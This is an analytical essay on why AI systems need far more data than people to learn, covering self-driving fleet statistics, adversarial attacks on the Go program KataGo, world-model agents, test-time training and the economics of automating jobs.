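Driving is the usual example of the human advantage, and it mixes speed of learning with robustness. Most teenagers can drive after about 20 hours of practice. In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun compares this with hundreds of thousands of hours for programs that imitate human drivers and millions for programs that learn by reinforcement. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel counts the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience as training too, and still finds that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

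The distances that these companies' cars have covered can be turned into hours at an assumed 25 miles an hour.

| Experience | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with practice plus childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's practice | 20 | 1 | – |
| Practice plus 16 years awake | 93,000 | 4,700 times | 1 |
| Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 (271 million) | 11 million | 540,000 times | 120 times |
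| Miles by Tesla customers with its supervised software (about 10 billion) | 400 million | 20 million times | 4,300 times |

Patel's figure fits Tesla's fleet, but Waymo's road miles are only about 100 times a childhood's equivalent. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds about 430 childhoods. By LeCun's figure for imitation, the program needs only two to ten times as many hours as a sixteen-year-old has been awake. Neither fleet total measures how many miles the software needed. The finished system drove Waymo's 271 million miles, mostly for its taxi service, and the company would have driven them even if the software had learned nothing from them.

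*Childhood* therefore explains much of the gap in hours, if an hour of crawling or football counts as much as an hour at the wheel, an assumption that favors the machine. Steven Byrnes grants that the teenager's earlier life counts, but maintains that no known general learning algorithm would drive like a person even after eighteen virtual years of upbringing and thirty hours at the wheel. He argues that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

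The writer Byrnes was answering doubts that the right algorithm would make the work so easy, partly because the resulting network might be too big for a car. Byrnes had already rejected network size as an explanation, along with the suggestion that training would cost too much. His argument has some force, since both companies had billions of dollars at stake. But a company that sells rides has little reason to give a program the equivalent of eighteen years of experience when it can buy cars and collect driving data directly. So the fact that nobody has done it is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be.

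*Rare events* are a separate cause. According to Waymo, human drivers in its cities are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets, or one every 265,000 miles. A learner covers about 500 miles in 20 hours of practice. Even if she is ten times as likely to have an injury crash as the average driver, she has a 98% chance of finishing practice without one. She can't have learned from practice how to avoid injuring people, and must rely on what she already knows about children, dogs and ice. A system without that knowledge has to encounter dangerous situations, in reality or in simulation, to learn how to handle them.

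A company must also show that its car is safe, which takes far more driving than anyone asks of a new driver. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A company whose cars have had no such crash needs about 14 million miles to be 95% confident that they do better, which would take one car 65 years of driving day and night.

Human and AI drivers are held to different standards of reliability. A teenager who can handle ordinary traffic can pass a driving test, and society accepts that new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Waymo aims to beat the average driver, and its rate of injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles, 5.6 times lower than the human benchmark. If driving errors fell with more data as slowly as the data penalty does for language models in the corrected scaling fit, a 5.6-fold reduction would take about 110 times as much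 data. The exponent in that fit comes from text, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a higher standard alone could raise the amount of data needed by two orders of magnitude.

The last common explanation is *the size of the network*. The scaling formula suggests that a network small enough to fit in a car needs more data for each improvement and eventually stops improving. Engineers have also spent a century adapting roads, signs and markings to human eyes and habits, which helps a teenager more than a self-driving car.

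These causes overlap, so their effects can't simply be multiplied together and compared with the table. Experiments could separate some of them, for example by training the same driving network at several sizes, or by measuring how much data it needs to drive as well as a novice and leaving the higher standard for later.

### What the driverless record measures

Waymo's driverless cars show that a system can learn slowly and still become dependable. By the company's count, they had three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles through the end of June 2026, while human drivers would have had about 58. The company also reports 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity than human drivers would have had.

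The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of the American car insurers, independently checked an earlier and smaller record. It found that Waymo's cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in four cities (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The comparison covered about 50 million Waymo miles and 64 crashes, as Carrier Management (2026) reports, and the result ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

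Most of this is evidence of reliability in familiar conditions. The study period included no freeway driving, and freeways account for 22% of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cars also often drive empty, so a collision can injure fewer people. Waymo itself cautions that it practically never snows where it measured its record (Auto.cz, *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*). The figures therefore do not show how the cars would cope with a snowy winter.

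Accident totals can also hide unusual failures. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that safety dashboards can work as publicity and play down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Other critics quoted there say that comparing a fleet full of expensive sensors with ordinary traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly proves the value of automatic emergency braking.

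IIHS's president, David Harkey, explains the difference by saying that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". In the study, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Drivers already know how to keep their distance. People can drive passably in a city they have never seen, yet fail at something they have done thousands of times because they are tired or looking at a phone. A self-driving car does not get tired, but it may be able to drive in fewer conditions. A single crash rate combines failures caused by lapses with failures caused by unfamiliar conditions, in proportions that depend on where and when people drive.

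### Looking for weak points

Language models can do a wide range of tasks but sometimes fail in ways that seem inconsistent with that range. The best-known example is Sutskever's programming session, in which a model fixes one bug by creating a second and then brings back the first. He offered Patel two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models focus too narrowly on the immediate request. Or developers may base training exercises on the public tests on which they want good scores. If the model then generalizes poorly, it will do better on those tests than in practical use.

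Patel suggested that developers could either add more kinds of exercise, so that models are trained in good judgement about a codebase as directly as in contest speed, or look for a method by which practice in one kind of exercise improves performance on others. Goddard and colleagues' results give the first remedy some support, since their small models could do tasks outside the range they were trained on when that range was wide enough. Their tasks differed only in direction, though, and nobody knows what difference in direction would correspond to the difference between a coding contest and work on a colleague's untidy program.

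Sutskever did not say how often such loops occurred, so his account provides no baseline for the models of late 2026. After each repair, a tester could easily count these failures by rerunning the checks for every earlier repair and recording how many now fail.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched systematically for a weak point in KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than any human player. They trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could easily beat this new program. Its most effective plan was to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the plan and won 14 of 15 games without a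 computer's help.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences: training on the positions that caused the defeat, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network with a different architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. Training had therefore taught the programs to handle particular rings, but not rings in general. The paper does not cover programs trained since then.

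People seem more robust here, because weak amateurs countered an attack that defeated KataGo, a superhuman Go program. But the comparison is somewhat unfair. The attacking program practised against KataGo over a huge number of games and could query its network to see what move it would choose. Nobody can play a human professional that many times to find a weakness, or see what move she would choose before she plays it.

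Researchers also alter familiar problems to see whether a model can still solve them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and in one version added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, when a problem mentioned that five of 44 kiwis were rather small, some models subtracted the five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65% with the added sentence.

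Developers have since replaced all of those 2024 models. In the reshuffled games of *Learn2Play Bench*, the 2026 model Claude Opus 5 lost only about a seventh of its learning speed when the surface details changed, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 lost more than half. Changes to the rules themselves are harder to handle, and the models that learned artificial languages had trouble when researchers altered more than one rule of the grammar.

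People fail such tests too. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which ones they had to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only about one person in ten gives the right answer, which is the vowel and the odd number. In 1982, Griggs and Cox gave students a problem with the same logic, about whether people drinking beer were over the legal age. Nearly three quarters solved it, but almost none of the same students solved the version with letters and numbers.

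The students could evidently reason correctly about drinkers, but the skill did not carry over to cards. Similarly, Dubey and colleagues' players took four minutes instead of two to finish a game when plain blocks replaced its familiar objects. Models and people both rely on content as well as form, so changing only the content of a test can make either perform worse. The size of the drop in the arithmetic study can't be compared with these results, because the researchers didn't give people the altered problems.

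In Sutskever's account of human robustness, people can judge how well they are doing because evolution gave them simple emotions, and simple mechanisms hold up in a wide range of situations where complicated ones do not. He mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. His counterexample is hunger, which guided our ancestors well when food was scarce but misleads people now that food is everywhere.

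## Whether one advance could close all four gaps

Sutskever thinks that people's speed, robustness and independence as learners may all come from one source. If so, finding it could help researchers improve several capacities of AI models at once. Other researchers have proposed more specific candidates, and some have built and tested theirs. None of those tests measured all four capacities in one model, so we have to judge each candidate from partial results.

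### One principle behind human learning

In their interview, Patel asked Sutskever whether he had a unified explanation of why people need fewer examples and less supervision yet still learn more robust skills. Sutskever replied that people are proof that such learning is possible, and that they suggest some underlying principle of machine learning. He added that the principle might not be enough if human neurons do more computation than researchers assume.

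The one ingredient Sutskever was willing to discuss is the value function, a learner's running estimate of how well a task will turn out. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. If a model spends a thousand steps on a proof and then judges the approach hopeless, training could discourage the choice that led there without waiting for a final score. Patel mentioned that DeepSeek's researchers thought such estimates might be hard to learn, because a model can take so many routes to an answer. Sutskever expects neural networks to manage it, but he says that anything a model can learn with a value function it can learn without one, only more slowly. A value function would therefore save rollouts without fixing poor generalization, which he regards as the fundamental problem.

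If somebody found the principle and networks drew broader conclusions from every training step, pre-training on the same text would produce a better prior. Fine-tuning on "A is B" might also teach the model that B is A, and its skills would hold up better when conditions changed. In-context learning might improve too, since models learn to use their context during pre-training.

Better generalization alone would not give a model retention, because a network whose weights never change after release keeps nothing from its work. Sutskever seems to recognize this, since he argues separately for continual learning, meaning lasting learning after release. He imagines releasing something like a very able fifteen-year-old who then learns a job. His plan therefore needs both a better way to learn and a model that can keep learning, and the second is partly up to developers.

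Sutskever's candidate is the broadest, and he has not published a mechanism for it. He doesn't think a test would need the largest computers. He says no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 2017-era GPUs. But no one can test the principle until he or someone else describes it.

### Very large networks and very little text

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes a testable candidate. He argues that ordinary training settles on the nearest set of weights that predicts the training text well. Those weights usually encode a mixture of memorized passages and statistical shortcuts, which work on similar text and fail elsewhere. The rule that produced the data may correspond to very different weights. To reach them, Gwern would train a network far too large for its data, using training steps so big that it can't settle into memorizing.

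Gwern starts from an effect called *grokking*. In the original experiment, a small network trained on arithmetic problems soon memorized them but got nearly every new problem wrong. Much later in training, with no new data, it began to get new problems right. Weight decay made this more likely. His explanation is that memorizing takes large, precise weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking, whereas a general rule can work with smaller, less precise ones.

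Large steps have a similar effect. Suppose the error near some solution is ½cw², where w is the network's distance from the solution and c measures how steeply the error rises. The gradient is cw, so a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance by 1 − ηc. With a learning rate of 0.5 and c = 1, the distance halves at every step. With c = 5, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so the network overshoots by more each time and moves away from the solution. A high learning rate therefore lets a network settle only in wide valleys, where the error rises gently. Gwern expects general solutions to lie in wide valleys because many different settings of the weights implement the same simple rule. His schedule alternates between high rates, which push the network out of narrow valleys, and low rates, which let it settle in the next valley.

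For a language model, he suggests more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on about 100 million words of varied and strictly filtered text. At 100 trillion, that is about 750,000 parameters per token, compared with 180 in the slowrun's ensemble of ten models. One pass over the text would take about as much computation as training a 26-billion-parameter model with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. A thousand passes would take about as much as training an 800-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens, which a large developer could do. Memory is a bigger difficulty, and so is time, because the steps have to run one after another and adding processors would hardly speed them up.

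Gwern expects such a model to be much more robust and to learn underlying rules from only as much text as a child gets. He also expects it to retain little of its training text and to do badly on tests of factual knowledge. A developer could add the facts afterwards through ordinary fine-tuning, then shrink the network to make it cheap to run.

Gwern's evidence is indirect. People forget most of what they read and generalize well, while language models do the reverse. Some people with extraordinary memories also struggle with abstraction. Kim Peek, who memorized whole books from infancy, couldn't explain many common proverbs. Gwern reads such cases as signs that memorizing and abstracting compete. The most data-efficient training recipes, including the slowrun's, also use oversized models, strong regularization and many passes over the data. But Peek had severe neurological problems, which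 could have caused both his memory and his difficulties, and the slowrun's tenfold saving is tiny compared with the gap Gwern wants to explain. Xu and colleagues found that scarce text hurts large models more than small ones, though Gwern could reply that they didn't use his schedule. He admits there is essentially no research on training language models above ten trillion parameters, or on using cyclical learning rates with large ones.

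Gwern proposes a pilot with arithmetic, where models of GPT-4's generation relied on partial rules and memorized answers. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and compare how quickly the error on them falls under different training recipes. The rate matters more than the starting error. Suppose the error falls in proportion to 1/D^0.3 with ordinary training and 1/D^0.6 with catapulting, where D is the amount of training. A catapulted model that starts with three times the error would catch up after about 39 times as much training. The researchers would then inspect the network to see whether it now carries out a real method of arithmetic. Newer models may need harder problems than the ones he had in mind.

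A pilot needing less compute would use small image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture in ways people barely notice. Gwern says that hardly any theory of these errors predicts that a small network would resist them merely because it trained for a long time on an unusual schedule. A large gain in robustness would therefore be informative. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the proposal predicts poor results until late in training and a supporter could say that the researchers stopped too soon. The researchers would have to agree beforehand on how long to train.

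Gwern also suggests that a model stuck on a hard problem could train on that problem repeatedly, trying a new answer after each update, until its weights reach a different kind of solution. He isn't worried about damage to other skills, because he thinks catastrophic forgetting doesn't happen in large pre-trained networks. Stern and colleagues observed forgetting in models below a billion parameters, so their result doesn't refute him. But he doesn't cite a test that measures retention after thousands of updates on one problem.

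### Practising inside a model of the world

Reinforcement learning usually takes a lot of experience because the agent has to try each action in the real environment. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a world model, a simulator that predicts the results of its actions, and does most of its practising or planning there.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took this to an extreme with an agent called Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft without playing it. The goal was to find a diamond, which requires gathering materials and making a series of tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid contractors playing, along with their inputs and a record of events such as obtaining an item.

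A network with two billion parameters learned to predict the next frames of video from earlier frames and actions. The researchers then trained it to predict what a contractor would do and whether a reward would follow, for each of 20 tasks such as making a particular tool. They then froze this video simulator and let the agent practise inside it, starting from moments in the recordings and using rewards predicted by the network.

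Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new, randomly generated world, and prompted it through the tasks in order. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, but found diamonds in only 0.7%. They also built an agent from Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, and trained it on the same recordings. That agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. OpenAI's earlier agent learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video and usually got no further than making sticks. Dreamer 4 did better than OpenAI's agent with about a hundredth of the data, but it was still far from a competent player.

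*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer that learned by playing, without human recordings. Every trained copy found a diamond within 100 million steps. That is about 1,400 hours of play if a step lasts a twentieth of a second, the game's own rate. The two results measure different things, since the older agents only had to find a diamond at some point during training.

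Hafner and colleagues also tested whether the simulator could apply what it learned about actions in one region of the game to other regions. They gave it video of the whole game but the players' inputs only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. They then had it predict the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, which have different scenery and materials. It recovered 76% to 80% of the benefit of having inputs for every region, depending on the measure of image quality. When they left the Nether out of the videos altogether, its predictions there were poor.

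EfficientZero V2 uses its world model to plan as well as to learn. Before each move it samples some possible actions, simulates their consequences, and spends more of its simulations on the ones that look promising. It also revisits old experience with its improved model to learn more from it. According to the LessWrong essay, it was tested on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps (about two hours) of play on each. On a scale where 1 is the human benchmark, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29.

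The program beat the human score on 15 games and fell short on 11. A few large wins raise its mean score relative to people's. In Demon Attack, it scored about 23,000 and people scored about 2,000. In Private Eye, it scored about 100 and people scored about 70,000. The ratios of its score to people's are 11.5 and 0.001, which average nearly 6 even though the program barely learned Private Eye. On nine of the games, people beat every reinforcement-learning program in the comparison. These games mostly require players to explore large mazes, wait for the right moment, or work towards distant rewards, so people's expectations about goals and objects probably help most there. In the grid games that Botos and colleagues used, the original EfficientZero needed roughly 25 times as many steps as people to win its first level.

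World models thus reduce the experience an agent needs from its actual environment, and Dreamer 4's network also gave the agent a better starting point than Gemma 3 did. Neither project tested whether an agent can still play an old game after learning a new one, and neither program adapts to a new task from a few examples in its context the way a language model does.

Self-driving is a harder test. According to the essay, Waymo and Tesla already train their cars in simulators learned from driving data. Their programs still need far more experience than a teenager does, so a learned simulator can't close the gap alone, at least for networks that fit in a car.

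### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes would not expect current world models to close the gap. He thinks the brain runs an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, and that this accounts for most of the difference in ability between people and language models. He points out that brains plan with a model of the world and have no equivalent of pre-training, which consists of directly imitating other people's output.

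A system built on such an algorithm could improve every capacity. It would start a new task with a model of the world, use that model to plan from the start, store what happened, and choose new actions when conditions changed. Byrnes also guesses that one consumer gaming processor would be enough to run an AI as capable and fast as a person, and even to train it from scratch. He says he bases this mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on people's sample efficiency.

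The evidence that one advance could close all four gaps is weaker than the evidence that an algorithm is missing. Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 use more computation to learn from less experience, so they don't suggest that a better algorithm would need little of both. The essay's writer agrees that some ideas are missing, especially about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new places and tasks, but expects them to resemble existing ones. The human brain shows that a physical system can learn as people do, but not that a single algorithm is responsible, since a brain also has an inherited starting point and years of childhood experience.

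Commenters on the LessWrong essay doubted that language models lack world models as completely as it suggests. One pointed out that when a model learns programming by reinforcement, the computer that runs its code already serves as a perfect simulator, and often takes less compute than a learned one. This commenter saw room for a learned simulator where real trials are slow, such as when training another network. The same commenter thinks that human planning depends on skipping detail. Someone planning a trip thinks of flying to Rome, not of each footstep, whereas most learned simulators advance one small action at a time. Language can describe events at any scale, which may be one reason language models plan as well as they do.

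### Training a model to go on training

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to update its own weights as it reads. The model attends only to the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on its own prediction error, so its weights retain some information from text it can no longer attend to.

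Researchers have updated models in use before, usually starting from weights trained as if nothing would change later. Tandon and colleagues instead look for the starting weights W₀ that give the lowest error when the model updates itself as it reads:

error(W₀) = average over blocks of ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁), where Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here ℓᵢ is the error on the i-th block of text, ∇ℓᵢ is its gradient, and Wᵢ₋₁ are the weights after the updates on all earlier blocks. Improving the starting weights W₀ requires computing how changing them would alter every later update, which means taking gradients of gradients. The starting weights are the model's prior, the steps are weight updates, and the fall in error along the text is adaptation, so one objective covers three things that developers usually handle separately.

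A model with a single weight w shows the difference this makes. Suppose that the error per block is w² on half of all documents, so the best weight is 0, and 0.1(w − 1)² on the other half, so the best weight is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step corrects the weight completely on the first kind but closes only a tenth of the distance on the second. Ordinary training minimizes w² + 0.1(w − 1)², which gives a starting weight of 0.09. If training takes the updates into account, documents of the first kind add an error of w² on their first block and none after that. Long documents of the second kind add 0.1(w − 1)² × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 0.53(w − 1)² in total. The best starting weight is then 0.34, and the total error is 22% lower than with a start of 0.09. Training has moved the starting weight, which is the model's prior, towards the value that suits the second kind of document,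 because the updates are slow to correct the weight there.

Tandon and colleagues trained models of up to three billion parameters, the largest on 164 billion tokens. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, their model gained as much from longer context as a transformer that attends to everything, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times faster. Its error was lower than the transformer's at every position, but most of that advantage came early in the text, and some appeared before the first update. The researchers suggest that their starting weights only have to suit the text immediately ahead, because later updates will adapt them to the rest. The updates helped only slightly in a toy version without attention that began from ordinary starting weights.

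The model did much worse when it had to recall an arbitrary detail. The researchers hid a pass-key in a long text and asked for it at the end. With 128,000 tokens, the model with full attention found the key 99% of the time, and theirs found it 6% of the time. Their model's attention covered only the last sixteenth of the text, or 6.25%, so it would have scored about the same if it found the key only when the key was in that part. The success rates at shorter lengths fit the same explanation. The weight updates had stored the subject and style of a text well enough to improve prediction, but not a string unrelated to the rest.

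Tandon and colleagues compare this to a person who remembers the ideas of an old lecture but not its first word. Much of human memory does work this way, but people can also remember an arbitrary fact, such as a new door code, when they know they will need it. For the freight clerk, the meaning of `~` is more like a door code than a writing style.

The method doesn't yet give the model lasting memory, because the model's weights return to W₀ for each new document. The researchers update only part of the network and keep frozen layers beside the changing ones, so the updates don't overwrite what the model learned in pre-training. This should help with forgetting, but they didn't test whether the model retains what it learned from one document after reading the next. They cite an earlier robot controller that learned during use and improved much more when it wasn't reset. They also cite models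 that handled changed conditions better after training briefly on each test case, for example by restoring hidden parts of it.

The remaining drawback is slow training, which takes 3.4 times as long as usual with texts of 8,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues hope to start from an ordinary pre-trained model and use their method only for the last part of training, but they haven't tried this.

### More scale

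Sutskever told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. The four capacities show why both claims could be true.

A larger model trained on more text starts with a better prior, and its error falls faster as context accumulates. Robustness sometimes improves too. In reshuffled games, for example, Claude Opus 5 lost less of its learning speed than the smaller Sonnet 5. But KataGo was far stronger than any human player and still lost to a trick that amateurs could use. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern cites a theory that such weak points arise because networks have too few parameters to draw smooth boundaries between cases. Under this theory, image classifiers are estimated to be at least a hundred times too small. If language models are too small by a similar factor, training one of the right size with the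 usual ratio of text to parameters would take far more text than exists, so Gwern wants a different training method.

Scaling up a model doesn't help it retain what it learns while its weights stay fixed. Scale also can't explain how people manage with so little text, since under the scaling formula even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of at most about 8.5. More computing power is also going into reinforcement learning, where Sutskever says each long rollout teaches the model relatively little. He describes this as a search for more productive uses of computation and doesn't really consider it scaling.

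### Several causes and several remedies

The LessWrong essay argues that closing the gap doesn't depend on finding a single missing ingredient. It attributes most of the apparent gap to comparing networks that start from nothing with people who have had years of experience, and to running small networks on cars and servers. It attributes the rest to several causes, each with a familiar remedy. World models would get more out of each experience, replay and synthetic text more out of each document, and better reward functions more out of each attempt, while continual learning would retain what was learned.

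The essay considers whether a better training algorithm could close all four gaps, and concludes that the algorithm is unlikely to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. The brain almost certainly doesn't use the standard algorithm, which sends error signals back through the network in a way that neurons probably can't. But the brain's rule has to work with slow, noisy cells that communicate mostly with their neighbours, and computer chips don't have those limits. Researchers have also proposed many alternatives to Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight changes. Developers still use Adam widely after more than a decade, although a newer method called Muon has brought real improvements.

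Most of the remedies require more computation. An agent that imagines a thousand games for every real one has to simulate them all, and a developer who rewrites each document many times has to generate all that text. The essay gives one clear exception, preliminary training on cellular automata, which appeared to save both text and computation. Stern and colleagues later found that this advantage disappeared when they compared methods at equal computation, so the essay's rule now looks better supported than when its writer proposed it.

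The essay says that the factors together look adequate to explain the gap, but it never adds up how much each remedy would contribute. For text, the measured savings are 23-fold at best, while the smallest estimate of the gap is about 11,000-fold. A child's other senses may account for much of the difference, but nobody has measured how much. One commenter tried to answer Patel's scaling argument with rough estimates and ran into difficulties. Even after pre-training, models also seem to need about a hundred times as much new data as people to learn each further skill, which unequal starting points don't explain as easily.

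Byrnes considers repeated text and simulated practice irrelevant to comparing people with machines, as he did with AlphaZero. Other commenters accepted the list of ingredients but doubted the conclusion. One wrote that sample efficiency is solved in the sense that transformers were solved twenty years before anyone published them. The parts may all exist, but no leading language model combines them, and nobody has a clear plan for doing so. Combining them could itself be the awaited advance, so the disagreement about one advance or several is partly about how to count. The commenter who stressed that people get feedback on their own mistakes expects that models trained more on their own mistakes would need less data and fewer parameters.

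### What would show a common cause

The claim that one advance would close all four gaps is already doubtful if it means that nothing less will close any of them. With its weights fixed, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, so the adaptation gap closed for one kind of task even though the model retained nothing afterward.

The weaker claim is that one advance would be enough to close all four gaps, even if other methods could also close each one. However, several existing methods improve one capacity while weakening another. Lee and colleagues' sleep method speeds up adaptation but makes predictions slightly worse when the model has no context yet. Helpful context reduces the errors that drive weight updates, so the model stores less of the lesson in its weights. Tandon and colleagues' model predicts long texts well but fails to recall a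 pass-key given earlier in the text.

These trade-offs show that the capacities are distinct, but they don't rule out a shared cause. Some of the trade-offs come from limited resources. A model that has to fit a whole book into a few layers will lose details that a model with more capacity might keep. Only the trade-off between a strong prior and robustness is unavoidable, because probabilities add up to 1. A learner that gives more probability to some rules has to give less to others, and will be slower or wrong when one of the less probable rules turns out to be true. A principle of learning can only help a learner give more probability to the rules the world actually follows, and people may have an advantage there because they interact with the world directly.

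A convincing experiment would compare two networks that differ only in the proposed advance, with the same number of parameters, training text, computation and harness. Both would be able to update their weights in use. Researchers would teach them invented rules and take the four measurements separately, as in the test with the freight code. If the advance is a common cause, the network that has it should need fewer examples, keep a larger share of its gain after other work, and lose less when conditions change.

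Better scores on all four tests wouldn't settle whether one advance could close all four gaps, because a good prior alone can raise every score. Researchers would have to include rules that pre-training makes no easier to guess, and report retention as a share of what each network had gained. They should also vary how much they use the new recipe, for example for a quarter, half or all of training. If the advance were a common cause, the four capacities would improve together as its use increased. If three improved and retention didn't, even with weight updates allowed, the advance would have a narrower effect than its supporters claim.

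The table rates the candidates by the evidence so far. "Shown" means that an experiment found an improvement, even if only in a limited setting. "Claimed" means that supporters expect an improvement or the proposal implies one. "No effect" means that the method in its current form does not change the capacity.

| Candidate | Prior | Adaptation in context | Retention | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
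| Sutskever's principle of generalization | Claimed | Claimed | No effect unless weights change in use | Claimed |
| Gwern's catapulted networks | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed for skills, with worse memory for facts | Claimed |
| World models (Dreamer 4, EfficientZero V2) | Shown in Minecraft | No effect | Untested, though learning took less outside experience | Shown for familiar actions in places seen only on video |
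| Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| End-to-end test-time training | Shown | Shown for general prediction, not for arbitrary details | No effect while each text starts afresh | Claimed, from results with related methods |
| More scale | Shown | Shown | No effect | Shown in some tests, not in others |

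## What the gaps imply for automation and AGI forecasts

A company can automate its accounting with a model that learns more slowly than a person, as long as the model does the work for less than an accountant costs. A forecast of automation therefore has to include the cost of training such a model and the number of customers who share that cost.

### Spreading the cost of a skill

Patel acknowledges in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that training models is far more wasteful than training people, but argues that developers can still profit from it. Someone who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer wouldn't be worth training, because a person can work on only one project at a time. A model can apply what it learned across billions of sessions, so the training cost is amortized and each session bears a tiny part of it.

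Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a person for a job that pays $100,000 a year costs $50,000. Training a model for the same job costs 1,000 times as much, or $50 million, and running it costs $20,000 a year for each post it fills. If 100,000 posts need the same skill, training the model costs $500 per post, a hundredth of the cost of training a person. Each post the model fills also costs $80,000 a year less to run than one filled by a person.

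If the job instead differs at every firm and each firm has ten such posts, the developer has to spend the $50 million again for each firm. That is $5 million per post, which the savings take 62 years to cover. Most jobs fall somewhere in between. If only a tenth of the skill is particular to the firm, that tenth costs $500,000 per post. If it also changes every year, the firm pays $500,000 a year per post to save $85,000, which is the $80,000 difference in running costs plus the $5,000 it would cost to retrain a person.

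| What the model has to learn | Training cost relative to a person | Posts sharing it | Training cost per post | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill that is the same everywhere | 1,000 times | 100,000 | $500 | At once |
| A skill that differs at each firm | 1,000 times | 10 | $5 million | After 62 years |
| A skill of which a tenth differs at each firm | 1,000 times | 10 | $500,000 | After about 6 years |
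| The same, and that tenth changes yearly | 1,000 times | 10 | $500,000 a year | Never |
| The same, with a more efficient learner | 100 times | 10 | $50,000 a year | Yes, by $35,000 a year |
| The same, in a firm with one such post | 100 times | 1 | $500,000 a year | Never |

According to the LessWrong essay, even if models stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely, companies could still automate jobs rapidly, because a second copy of a trained model costs only the computation to run it. People would keep an economic niche in work that costs more to automate than it does in wages, and in work that changes faster than developers can train a model for it or the model can learn it in context. The invented numbers support this argument for a firm with ten posts but not for a firm with one, so much depends on how many people do nearly the same job.

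The example also assumes that enough training data can be bought. Suppose a new insurance clerk needs 50 cases to learn how one firm handles unusual claims, and a model needs 100 times as many. If the firm sees 200 such claims a year, collecting 5,000 of them would take 25 years. Amortizing the training cost would not shorten that wait.

### Which work leans on which capacity

Common tasks depend mostly on *the prior*, which developers can extend by training on more examples. Patel notes that companies automated much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents long before modern AI, because it was predictable. A newer example is polishing Word documents, where training a model may take hundreds of experts, but millions of customers want the result.

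Other jobs rely on *adaptation*, because a newcomer can learn their particulars from documents. Programming is the best example. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that users of its programming agent rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel suggested that the codebase serves as an outside memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model that reads the codebase learns at once what takes a new engineer six months. They may both be right. A job is easier to automate when more of the knowledge it requires is written down, and firms can write down more of it.

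Patel's example of work that needs *retention* is video editing. His editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He says a language model does a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't coach it to improve as he would an employee. Amodei expects a future system to study the earlier interviews, the edit history and the audience's comments, and to ask Patel and his staff questions, which would replace months of experience with one long session of reading.

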